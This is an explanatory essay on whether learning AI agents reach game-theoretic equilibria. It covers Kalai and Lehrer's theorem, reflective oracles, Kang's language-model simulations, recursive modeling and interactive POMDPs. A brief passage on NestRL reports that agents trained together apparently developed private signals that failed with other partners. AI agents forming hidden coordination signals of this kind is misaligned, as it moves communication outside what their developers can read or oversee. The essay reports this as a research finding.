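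This defence makes equilibrium reasonable in many settings, but it gives up Harsanyi's original argument. If Ann and Bob can rely on each other to choose Bach because their friends always do, the belief that makes their choices an equilibrium comes from what they know about their friends. Kadane and Larkey had said that a player should base her probabilities on that kind of evidence.

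## Do expected-utility maximisers who learn about each other reach an equilibrium?

The equilibrium approach requires players to start with correct beliefs about each other. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can instead learn about each other from past moves. Players who update their beliefs this way and maximise expected utility end up in an equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds when the others are learning too.

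### One update

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates by staying quiet or defects by informing on the other. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of play. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he ignores her moves and cooperates at random half the time.

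In the first five rounds, both cooperate. Tit-for-tat was certain to produce Bob's five moves, while random play had a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of producing them. By Bayes' rule, Ann's new probability for tit-for-tat is

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/32) ≈ 0.78.

Her probability that Bob will cooperate in the next round has risen from 0.55 at the start to about 0.89.

Ann needs a belief about Bob's whole strategy, including how he would react to moves she hasn't made. If Bob plays at random, she gains 1 by defecting in any round and loses nothing later. If he plays tit-for-tat, he will punish a defection in the next round. How much that punishment matters to her depends on her *discount factor*, the weight she gives each round relative to the one before. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating throughout is a best response to tit-for-tat if her discount factor is at least 1/2.

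If Bob is playing tit-for-tat, Ann's predictions must become accurate as long as she keeps cooperating. The probability she originally gave to his whole sequence of moves equals the product of the probabilities she gave to each move just before he made it. After *n* rounds of cooperation, this product is 0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ. It never falls below 0.1, so the later probabilities in the product must approach 1.

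The 10% she initially gave the truth is her *grain of truth*. It also limits how often a deterministic opponent can surprise her. Each time she gives his actual move a probability of one half or less, the product of her probabilities for his moves at least halves. Since the product can't fall below 0.1, this can happen at most three times. If she had given his strategy a prior probability of one in a million, the limit would be 19. But the surprises can come at any time. An opponent who imitates tit-for-tat for a thousand rounds and then starts defecting can still surprise her when he does.

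### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer turned this idea into a theorem about equilibrium in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out its conditions. The players repeat the same game forever and observe all past actions. Each player knows her own payoffs, has independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and plays a strategy that maximises her expected discounted payoff given those beliefs. She doesn't need to know her opponents' payoffs or even believe that her opponents are rational.

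The remaining condition, the grain of truth, is that each player's prior must give positive probability to anything the players' actual strategies could produce with positive probability. A prior that gives positive probability to the others' true strategies meets this condition.

Under these conditions, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for every ε above zero, with probability one there is a time after which play is within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player could gain more than ε by deviating alone.

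A 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the "merging of opinions", which generalises the argument about Ann's product of probabilities, implies that the players' predictions become accurate. Each player then chooses a best response to something very close to what will happen. This leaves a gap in the argument, because Ann may still be wrong about how Bob would react to a move she never makes.

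*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) closes this gap with a proof based on work by Thomas Norman. The proof constructs new strategies that match the players' actual moves for as long as nobody deviates. If Ann deviates, Bob reacts as she expected him to, and if Bob deviates, Ann reacts as he expected her to. Neither player would want to deviate from the new strategies, because each has already judged that deviating wouldn't benefit them. The new strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and they produce the same play as the original ones.

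This result is an achievement for the decision-theoretic approach. The conditions for Nash equilibrium in a single meeting required players to know one another's conjectures. Here, players start with different and possibly very inaccurate beliefs, and move towards equilibrium as they learn from experience.

### Which equilibrium, and what nobody finds out

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Kalai and Lehrer's example, which Wyeth and colleagues describe, uses a set of trigger strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In all but one of them, a player cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. In the remaining one, the player defects only if the opponent has defected, and then does so forever. If Ann believes that Bob is using a strategy from this set, her best response is also in the set. Once either player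 has defected, she expects Bob to defect forever, so she does too. Before that, she cooperates until she thinks Bob is likely to defect soon, and then defects before he does.

If both players reason this way, they have a grain of truth whatever probabilities they give to the strategies in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on. Learning makes the players' beliefs fit together, but it doesn't solve the problem of equilibrium selection. Two pairs of equally rational players with the same payoffs can finish with 2 each per round or 1 each, depending only on their priors.

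Players also need not learn anything about situations that never arise. Suppose Ann and Bob defect in every round. Bob would start cooperating as soon as Ann did, but she is certain he never would, so she never tries. Her predictions are right every time. If she is patient, their actual strategies are not an equilibrium, because she would gain by cooperating. But their moves are the same as in the equilibrium where both always defect, so neither Ann nor an observer who saw only the moves could tell the difference. The theorem guarantees only this resemblance in play.

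### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

The set of trigger strategies works because the best responses to it are also in it. Leike and colleagues point out that this stops being true if tit-for-tat is added. If both players have just defected and Ann thinks Bob may be playing tit-for-tat, it may be worth cooperating once to get him to cooperate again. But no trigger strategy cooperates after a defection, and tit-for-tat does not cooperate when the opponent has just defected. Ann's best response is then a strategy that Bob considers impossible, if his beliefs cover the same set. Leike and colleagues say that this is typical, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more sophisticated than anything in her prior.

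In matching pennies, an expected-utility maximiser can fail to learn a simple pattern in her opponent's play. Suppose Ann, who wins if the coins match, believes that Bob shows heads with some fixed frequency that she doesn't know, and has no initial leaning either way. Her best response is to show whichever side he has shown more often. Bob has the same kind of belief about her, so he shows the opposite of whichever side she has shown more often. If both show heads when the counts are level, Bob shows heads once, then tails five times, then heads nine times, then tails thirteen times. An observer who noticed the pattern could predict most of his moves, but Ann can't because her prior contains only fixed frequencies, none of which produces runs that keep getting longer.

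A richer prior doesn't obviously help. A player who best responds exactly is deterministic except when she is indifferent, so her moves follow from a rule and the history of play. If Bob's prior included Ann's rule, he would learn it and then win every round. But if Ann's prior included Bob's response, she would learn that too and change her moves, and so stop following the rule Bob had learned.

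John Nachbar proved general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. As Wyeth and colleagues report them, they apply to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is weakly dominant and a player does badly if she has to commit to a definite action. Nachbar showed that no set of strategies can meet all of the following conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
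- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that always chooses an action to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified another obstacle in 2001. If the payoffs in matching pennies are altered by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that heads and tails give a player exactly equal expected utility is zero, so rational players don't randomise. If they predict each other correctly, one of them is failing to take advantage of the prediction, which a rational player wouldn't do. Foster and Young concluded that for almost every such alteration, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

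This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's purification theorem, in which small private variations in payoffs make deterministic players look random. Those variations are drawn again for each encounter. A payoff that stays the same for the whole repeated game can't keep producing new uncertainty.

According to Kang, Norman observed in 2022 that players need to predict and best respond only along the path they actually follow, not after every possible history. This removes Nachbar's contradiction for many games, but it persists in a class that Norman calls MM\*.

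Whether a game is in this class depends on two numbers for each player. The first is the best payoff she can get by committing to a definite action, if her opponent then chooses whichever best response is worst for her. The second is the lowest payoff to which her opponent could hold her by choosing probabilities for his actions, if she responds as well as she can. The game is MM\* if the first number is lower than the second for every player. Matching pennies is MM\* because a player who commits to heads loses a dollar, whereas an opponent who has to fix his probabilities in advance can at best hold her to breaking even. The concert game is not MM\*, since Ann gets 2 by committing to Bach and Bob could hold her to 2/3. The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are not MM\* either.

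Kang informally describes the condition as excluding games without a pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors. This is only roughly right, because in some games without a pure equilibrium a player still does well by committing. But the description correctly identifies that learning is hardest in games where being predictable hurts every player.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues took a different approach and built a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. If two programs try to predict each other in the natural way, by running each other's code, neither ever finishes, because Ann's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Ann's, and so on.

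A *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids the simulation. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program in the question may itself consult the oracle. If the true probability is above *p*, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below *p*, the oracle must answer no. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. (It also has some freedom when a program might never produce an output.)

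The oracle avoids a paradox because it can randomise. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Neither output is then more likely, and in this borderline case the oracle is allowed to randomise.

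The set of strategies consists of everything that a program with random coin flips can compute with the help of one such oracle. It contains every ordinary computable strategy. It also contains a player's Bayesian mixture of all the strategies in the set, and a best response to that mixture. To choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, the player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

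½ × (value of the first action − value of the second action + 1),

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomise and the player does whatever it says.

Perfectly rational players can therefore behave randomly in matching pennies, even though neither wants to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with beliefs over this whole set satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

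The 2016 paper had asserted that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied, but according to Wyeth and colleagues it didn't prove this, and it wrongly held that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. (Leike and Taylor are also authors of the later paper.)

Nachbar's result doesn't apply here because the set violates its condition about deterministic strategies. The set contains a strategy that, in each round, queries the oracle about what the next program on a list of all programs would do and then does the opposite, so no deterministic strategy in the set can agree with it in every round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is countable, so it can't include payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' expected utilities enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

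No computer could be a reflective oracle, but one can approximate it. Leike and colleagues describe a search that starts with rough answers to the first question on a list, then adds a question and more precision at each step, backtracking whenever the answers become inconsistent. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close the current answers are. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called *limit-computable*. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to players with more than two actions and apply it to agents that predict their own actions. These results show that mutual learning is logically possible, which Nachbar's work had put in doubt, but they are still far from a practical algorithm.

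The construction also depends on all players having the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that "it is hard to see how" this assumption can be justified, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption serves much the same purpose as Aumann's common prior, and is no easier to justify for players who begin as strangers.

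### When the game itself is unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs from the start. A program in a new environment may have to learn its payoffs, and may not know that other agents are present. Leike and colleagues show that in this setting a Bayes-optimal player, who maximises expected utility under her prior, can permanently fail to reach equilibrium even with a grain of truth.

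In their example, two people play repeated matching pennies without knowing it. The player who wants to match repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first player wins 2/3 of the rounds and the other wins 1/3. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each has what Leike and colleagues call a *dogmatic* prior, which assigns a very high probability to never receiving anything again if she departs from her routine. Given that belief, experimenting would be foolish, so she never does it and never finds out that the belief is false.

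*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, avoids this problem. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to her current probabilities, instead of averaging over all of them. She acts as if it were true for a while, then draws again. After five rounds of the opening example, Ann would have about a 78% chance of acting as if Bob were playing tit-for-tat, and would otherwise act as if he were playing at random. A player with a dogmatic prior would occasionally draw a hypothesis under which it is safe to try something new, and would learn from the result.

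An earlier paper by Leike and others had shown that a single Thompson sampler in an unknown environment eventually does almost as well, on average, as someone who knew the environment. To each player, the game and the other players together form an environment. If each player's environment is in the set she is learning about, the single-agent result applies to all of them. Leike and colleagues conclude that the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches one. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable, and the result holds for any computable game, including games that don't repeat.

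This standard of success is weaker than it may appear, because it compares what the player achieves with the best she could do from her current situation. If an experiment has destroyed most of her opportunities, she counts as successful once she makes the best of what is left. The dogmatic player was wrong about the danger in matching pennies, but her caution could save her in an environment with real traps, where a Thompson sampler might get caught. Exploration makes convergence possible, but it involves risks that an expected-utility maximiser would have declined.

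### Kang's theorem for agents that sample

Kang applies this theory to language models. Their outputs are partly random, and in studies that Kang cites, they don't reliably take the best action given the beliefs they report. Kang therefore models an agent that samples one opponent strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to that strategy. Kang calls this *posterior-sampling best response*. It resembles Thompson sampling, except that in the basic version the agent knows the payoffs and is uncertain only about its opponents.

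Responding to a single sampled strategy can be worse than responding to the whole belief. Kang proves that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would pick different strategies:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*(*g*)²,

where *p*(*g*) is the agent's current probability for opponent strategy *g*. With Ann's 78% and 22%, *D* is about 0.34. If both players cooperated for five more rounds, her probability for tit-for-tat would be about 99%, and *D* would be less than 0.02. The randomness stops mattering once the evidence has settled which strategy the opponent is using. It is also harmless for an agent to remain undecided between strategies that would call for the same choices from now on, and Kang's main result requires only that the agent's beliefs concentrate on such a group.

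If every agent samples in this way, their play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. Kang assumes that the game is not MM\*, that each agent has a finite menu of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one, and that each agent carries out the plan it has selected. A further theorem extends the result to agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, provided that the true payoffs are also on a finite menu.

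Kang also studies agents that look only one round ahead. Such an agent predicts its opponent's next move and best responds to it. If its predictions become accurate, it will reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. This rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agent never considers how much defecting will lower its payoffs in later rounds.

### The simulations

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, which played against a copy of itself under one of three decision rules. Under the *direct* rule, the model chose an action with its built-in reasoning switched off. Under *predict-then-act*, it predicted the opponent's next move and was then asked for the best action given that prediction. Under *posterior sampling*, it picked the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program worked out the response.

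Kang used five games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the concert game in which the players prefer different outcomes. In the promotions game, two sellers can take turns offering discounts. In the Samaritan game, a helper faces a recipient who may work or shirk. In the lemons game, a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Kang ran each combination of game and rule 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and scored rounds 190 to 200.

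The first experiment counted a round as a success if the players' actions matched either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. This test is lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count, so the players fail only if one cooperates and the other defects. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that the direct rule scored 0% in the lemons game.

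In the second, more demanding experiment, the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern and told the model to strongly expect its opponent to follow it. The third experiment repeated this without telling the model the payoffs, so the agents had to learn them from noisy private rewards. The table gives the percentage of scored rounds in which both players followed the pattern.

| Game | Direct, known payoffs | Predict-then-act, known | Posterior sampling, known | Direct, unknown payoffs | Predict-then-act, unknown | Posterior sampling, unknown |
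|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert game variant | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotions | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

On the lenient test with unknown payoffs, posterior sampling scored 90.5% in the Samaritan game and 100% in the others. The direct rule fell to 69.1% in the Samaritan game and scored 94.5% in the lemons game. Predict-then-act fell to 60.0% in the Samaritan game and 70.9% in promotions. Both scored 100% in their remaining games.

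Kang takes the contrast in the table as evidence that short-sighted reasoning can't sustain cooperation, while reasoning about the opponent's whole strategy can. The difference is large, but the concert game doesn't fit this explanation. Matching the other player is already the best choice in a single round of that game, and Kang's calculations confirm that the players don't need to care about the future. A short-sighted player who expects the opponent to follow the pattern should therefore follow it too. The score of 0% suggests that the model didn't properly use the information in the prompt, which may also have contributed to its failures in the other games.

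The rules also differed in how much the model did. Under posterior sampling, the language model only named a strategy for the opponent, and ordinary code then simulated the possible responses and selected the best one. In the second experiment, the prompt had already named the strategy to expect. When payoffs were unknown, code also did all the learning about them. The simulations show that a language model attached to a planning program can keep up a cooperative pattern that someone has suggested to it, but not that the model would find such a pattern by itself or plan its own part in it.

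### Do the assumptions hold for deployed models?

The assumption that an agent's menu includes its opponent's true strategy is the grain-of-truth assumption again, and it is the hardest to defend. Kang verifies it for menus containing the cooperative strategy and seven simple alternatives, such as always taking the same action, but only by assuming that the opponent follows the cooperative strategy. The opponent is in fact another posterior sampler, whose moves depend on its own changing beliefs, and that strategy is not on the menu. Tit-for-tat caused the same difficulty for the trigger strategies. The missing strategy does little harm in the simulations because the prompt leads both copies to the same pattern from the start. Two agents from different companies, with different instructions and menus, would not have a shared prompt to coordinate them.

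The theorem also treats the opponent's strategy as fixed from the beginning, though Kang explains that a fixed strategy can include learning. But the theorem doesn't cover a developer replacing the model or rewriting its instructions halfway through, unless the menu already included a strategy with that change. In the prompt, Kang tells the model that the opponent's strategy may have changed and that recent rounds should count for more. This is sensible advice for a real agent, but it differs from the Bayesian updating in the theorem.

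To support the claim that language models update like Bayesians, Kang cites work on how they learn from examples in a prompt, mostly in stable, repetitive settings. Measurements are needed to tell whether the beliefs that models report in games behave this way. Kang's agents also see every past action, but many deployed agents can't observe everything their opponents do. For example, a shopping agent may see a seller's price but not what the seller offered anyone else.

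These results all concern long-run play, and none gives a number of rounds by which play will be close to equilibrium. Kang scored the simulations only after 189 rounds. A pricing program that changes its prices every hour would reach that many in about eight days, but two agents that meet once to negotiate a contract have no earlier rounds to learn from and can rely only on their priors.

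## How can an agent plan against others who are also modelling it?

An agent with only a prior can still predict much of its opponent's behaviour by working through the opponent's decision problem. If Ann knows what Bob wants and what he expects of her, she can calculate what he will do. But what he expects of her depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. The equilibrium approach avoids this regress by looking for strategies at which every level of the reasoning gives the same answer. An agent that plans from its own beliefs has to stop reasoning at some level, and its choice may depend on which level that is.

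### The Recursive Modeling Method

The Recursive Modeling Method, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz developed with Edmund Durfee, ends the regress where the agent has no more information. The agent lists possible models of each of the others and gives each model a probability. Gmytrasiewicz distinguishes three kinds. An *intentional* model represents the other as a rational agent with its own payoffs, information and models of others. A *sub-intentional* model predicts behaviour without assuming any reasoning behind it, and may be just a probability for each action. A *no-information* model is used where the agent has nothing further to base a prediction on, and gives every action equal probability.

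Only intentional models contain further models, so each branch of the structure ends in one of the other two kinds. In Gmytrasiewicz's example, two robots could each go to either of two observation points, and trees may hide the second point from the second robot. If they do, the branch ends because the first robot knows that the second has no basis for modelling it. If they don't, the second robot may well be modelling the first, but the branch still ends because the first doesn't know how.

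The agent solves the structure from the bottom up by dynamic programming, which means solving the smallest subproblems first and reusing the answers. It uses the action probabilities at the end of a branch to compute a best response one level up. That response becomes the prediction for the next level, and so on until the agent reaches its own decision. In the example, the first robot concludes that the other is unlikely to go to the second point, so it goes there itself. Equilibrium analysis with common knowledge gives two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the points between the robots.

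When the agent sees what another agent does, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of its models, as Ann did when working out whether Bob was playing tit-for-tat.

### A stag hunt

In the earlier stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. If hunting the stag alone is worth nothing, Ann should hunt it only when she thinks the probability that Bob will join her is above 3/4.

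Ann gives probability 0.7 to an intentional model in which Bob has no information about her. This Bob thinks she is equally likely to hunt either animal, so the stag is worth ½ × 4 = 2 to him and he hunts the hare. She gives the remaining 0.3 to a sub-intentional model in which Bob hunts the stag 80% of the time. Her overall probability that he will hunt the stag is therefore

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

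The stag is worth 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 to her and the hare is worth 3, so she hunts the hare.

Now suppose Bob hunts the stag. The first model gave this a probability of zero, so Ann rules that model out and is left with the second. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to her, and she switches to it. Equilibrium analysis identifies two possible outcomes, both hunting stag or both hunting hare, but it does not determine which will occur or how Ann should revise her beliefs after Bob's move.

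Ann's quick change of mind depends on a detail of her first model. Suppose she allows for a 5% chance that a hare hunter goes after the stag by mistake. After seeing Bob hunt the stag once, she gives the second model a probability of about 0.87 and thinks he will hunt the stag again with a probability of about 0.70. The stag is then worth only 2.82, so she stays with the hare until she has seen him hunt the stag twice. The no-information model is also sensitive to detail. If hares lived in two woods and Bob thought Ann was equally likely to choose the stag, the first wood or the second wood, he would expect her to hunt the stag one time in three instead of one in two. The calculation always gives Ann a definite choice, but she could defend several versions of the calculation.

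### The air-defence experiment

Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on the air-defence problem mentioned earlier, in which two units, each with three interceptors, face six incoming missiles. The units had no agreed plan. The value of firing at a missile was its threat, based on its warhead size and distance from the territory, multiplied by the probability of hitting it. Gmytrasiewicz compared several kinds of team over 100 runs by the number of missiles they targeted and the damage they could expect to suffer.

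Teams in which both units used the Recursive Modeling Method did better on both measures than human teams and teams whose units ignored each other. The people, graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering, did about as well as the units that ignored each other. Some targeted the three leftmost or rightmost missiles, depending on which side they were defending, and so wasted interceptors when the missiles came in through the middle. Others chose the largest missiles. Gmytrasiewicz expected that air-defence specialists would have done better.

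The experiment is good evidence that modelling a partner is better than ignoring one. But it doesn't test the paper's main contrast, between modelling and equilibrium, because none of the teams played an equilibrium strategy. How well such a team would have done depends on how its units chose among the equilibria. In the simplified version with identical missiles, two units with a shared rule for choosing one of the twenty equilibria would cover all six missiles every time. If each unit instead picked an equilibrium at random, they would cover all six one time in twenty and would cover 4.5 on average, which is no better than choosing targets at random.

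### Interactive POMDPs

The stag hunt calculation has a serious flaw if Bob reasons as Ann does, with the same two models. Both hunt the hare in the first round. Each sees the other do so and raises the probability of the no-information model from 0.7 to 0.92. They go on hunting hares forever, although either would switch after seeing the other hunt the stag once. Neither of Ann's models describes the real Bob, because neither includes a Bob who responds to what she does.

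If Ann knew how Bob would respond, she could hunt the stag once as a signal. She would lose 3 in the first round and gain 1 in every later round, so the signal would be worthwhile if more than three rounds followed. To see this, she needs a better model of Bob and a way to plan over several rounds. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) provides both by extending a standard model of single-agent planning.

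That standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent can't directly see which of a set of states the world is in. Its actions change the state with known probabilities and bring rewards, and its observations give it imperfect information about the state. It keeps a probability distribution over the states and uses it to choose its actions. A POMDP can include other agents only as noise in the environment, so the agent never learns anything about them.

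In an *interactive POMDP*, the state includes the other agent as well. If *S* is the set of physical states and *M* is the set of possible models of Bob, Ann's beliefs are about the pairs

*IS* = *S* × *M*.

An intentional model of Bob includes his beliefs, which may also be about Ann's models. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can directly observe or alter the other's models, so Ann can change Bob's beliefs only through actions whose effects he observes.

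Suppose Ann takes action *a* and observes *o*. She doesn't see Bob's action *c* or his observation *w*. Her new probability for physical state *s*′ and model *m*′ is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) = β Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · Pr(*c* | *m*) · Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*) · Pr(*o* | *s*′, *a*, *c*) · Pr(*w* | *s*′, *a*, *c*) · τ(*m*, *c*, *w*, *m*′),

where the sum covers every earlier state *s* and model *m*, and everything Bob might have done and observed. The factor τ is 1 if a Bob who fits model *m* would fit model *m*′ after doing *c* and observing *w*, and 0 otherwise. The constant β makes the probabilities add up to one. Ann has to predict what Bob did, what he then saw and how it changed his mind, and the last of these requires her to carry out his belief update inside her own.

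The value of a belief is what Ann can expect to earn from it if she plans as well as possible:

*U*(*b*) = max over *a* of { Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · Pr(*c* | *m*) · *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) + γ Σ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) · *U*(*b*′) }.

The first sum is her expected reward in this round, which is all the stag hunt calculation included. The second is the value of the beliefs she may hold next, weighted by their probability and by her discount factor γ. The benefit of a signal appears in the second term. If the stag hunt repeats forever, signalling to a Bob who will respond is worthwhile when γ is above 3/4.

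Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize has a payoff of 10, and meeting the tiger has a payoff of −100. A player, Ann, can also listen for a growl, which has a payoff of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. With one decision left, opening a door is worthwhile only if Ann is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. She therefore needs two growls from the same side, which make her about 97% sure. In the two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever Ann or the other player, Bob, opens one. Ann can't see Bob, but she can hear doors creak. If he has just opened a door, the growls she heard earlier no longer help her locate the tiger.

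If Ann uses a POMDP, she treats Bob as noise and assumes that he opens each door with probability 0.1 in every round. An interactive POMDP lets her consider what Bob has probably heard. In one case with two rounds left, she calculates a 97% probability that he will listen, so she can put more trust in the growls. The value of the game is higher with the interactive model when two or three rounds are left, and the same when one is left. These values are calculated on the assumption that Ann knows everything about Bob except his beliefs. If her model were wrong, she could lose the advantage, and a clever opponent might exploit her.

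Nested beliefs can go on forever, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent can then only approximate the best plan. They therefore define a finite version. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on. (Level-k models of how people play games have a similar structure.)

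To predict an opponent who reasons at a given level, an agent has to reason one level deeper. Two agents can't each reason one level deeper than the other, so at least one of them must be using too simple a model of the other. Sometimes an agent can predict another without nested models. Ann could use a sub-intentional model in which Bob hunts the hare until he sees her hunt the stag. This would predict him correctly, but she would have to think of including it among the models she considers.

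### What each approach costs

An agent that considers *M* models at each level and reasons to level *l* has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP over a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

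Additional agents also increase the computation required, even without nesting. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies an agent that has to cross a grid without hitting anyone and doesn't know where the others are going. To compute an exact one-step lookahead, the agent has to consider every combination of its own actions and the others' possible policies and actions. With four agents, five actions each and 85 possible destinations for each of the other three, there are about 384 million combinations. Looking two steps ahead squares this number.

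How long it takes to find an equilibrium depends heavily on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds one quickly. For general-sum games, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no fast way to find it. In 2006, computer scientists proved that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large class for which they think there is no fast general method. Finding an equilibrium with a high total payoff is harder still, since it is NP-hard.

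These results don't show that either approach takes less computation in general. When two players play a game once and the payoffs are given in a table, responding to a belief is much easier than finding an equilibrium. Ann needed only a few multiplications for the stag hunt. The decision-theoretic approach takes much more computation when there are many rounds, hidden information and several levels of nesting. Many rounds and hidden information also make the equilibrium approach difficult, because the analyst has to solve every player's planning problem together, but the analyst doesn't have to choose a level of nesting at which to stop.

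Worst-case results can also be misleading about practice. In Zhu and Lin's grid, an optimal set of paths without collisions is an equilibrium, and finding one is NP-hard, but specialised programs can do it quickly. Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners against sensible opponents, opponents that sometimes chased the agent, and copies of the same planner. Planners that only followed an equilibrium were never the best. They had to guess where the others were going, and the others were often not following the same plan. Equilibria were more useful for roughly estimating how good a position was, in a planner that also looked ahead using its beliefs about the others.

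One of the simplest planners did well in most cases. It ruled out any move that could lead to a collision if the others acted in some possible way, then took the most direct route still open. This required almost no modelling of the other agents. The planner suits problems where collision is the main danger, though it could get stuck forever behind an agent that had stopped in its way.

### Making nested planning practical

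Zhu and Lin planned for up to 50 agents, but only by assuming that the others follow fixed policies and never learn. Other approximations keep the agents' nested models of each other and simplify something else. For example, *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent as if everyone could see the whole physical state, so the computation needed for that prediction grows only in proportion to the number of nesting levels and rounds.

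*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the calculation with training. Its agents play a version of Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to test cooperation. Two players must choose the same one of three dishes and each supply an ingredient, without communicating. *NestRL* trains level-1 players to adapt to level-0 players, which follow fixed policies. It then freezes the level-1 players and trains a level-2 agent to work with them. A neural network summarises what has happened so far, and the agent learns in training how partners who adapt will respond, so it never calculates a nested belief. Each level needs training only once, so the computation doesn't multiply with depth as it does in the exact method.

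Level-1 players learned to wait, committing to a dish after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes, while the level-2 agent learned to commit first, doing so in 79.6% of episodes. The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of attempts with unfamiliar level-1 partners, compared with 63% for an agent of the same design trained only with fixed partners. Five other designs also did better after nested training.

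The result also shows a weakness of training agents together to reach an equilibrium. These agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with others, sometimes failing even when both had settled on the same dish. They had apparently developed private signals during training. Freezing the lower level makes this much less likely, because a partner that isn't learning can't help invent a signal.

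The unfamiliar partners in this test came from the same training procedure, so they were the type of partner the level-2 agent had prepared for. A study with 25 people is therefore more informative, though small. The people and the level-2 agent delivered 79.6% of their dishes, compared with 52.0% for people working with the strongest rival method, and the agent's results improved over consecutive episodes with the same person. All the tasks were cooperative, so the study doesn't show how nested training would work against someone who benefits from misleading the agent. Biswas and colleagues also did not test any level above 2.

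For language models, *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) limits the recursion to a short window in turn-based games. The model infers what the opponent intended by its last move, chooses its own move and predicts the opponent's reply.

### When two agents reason to the wrong depth

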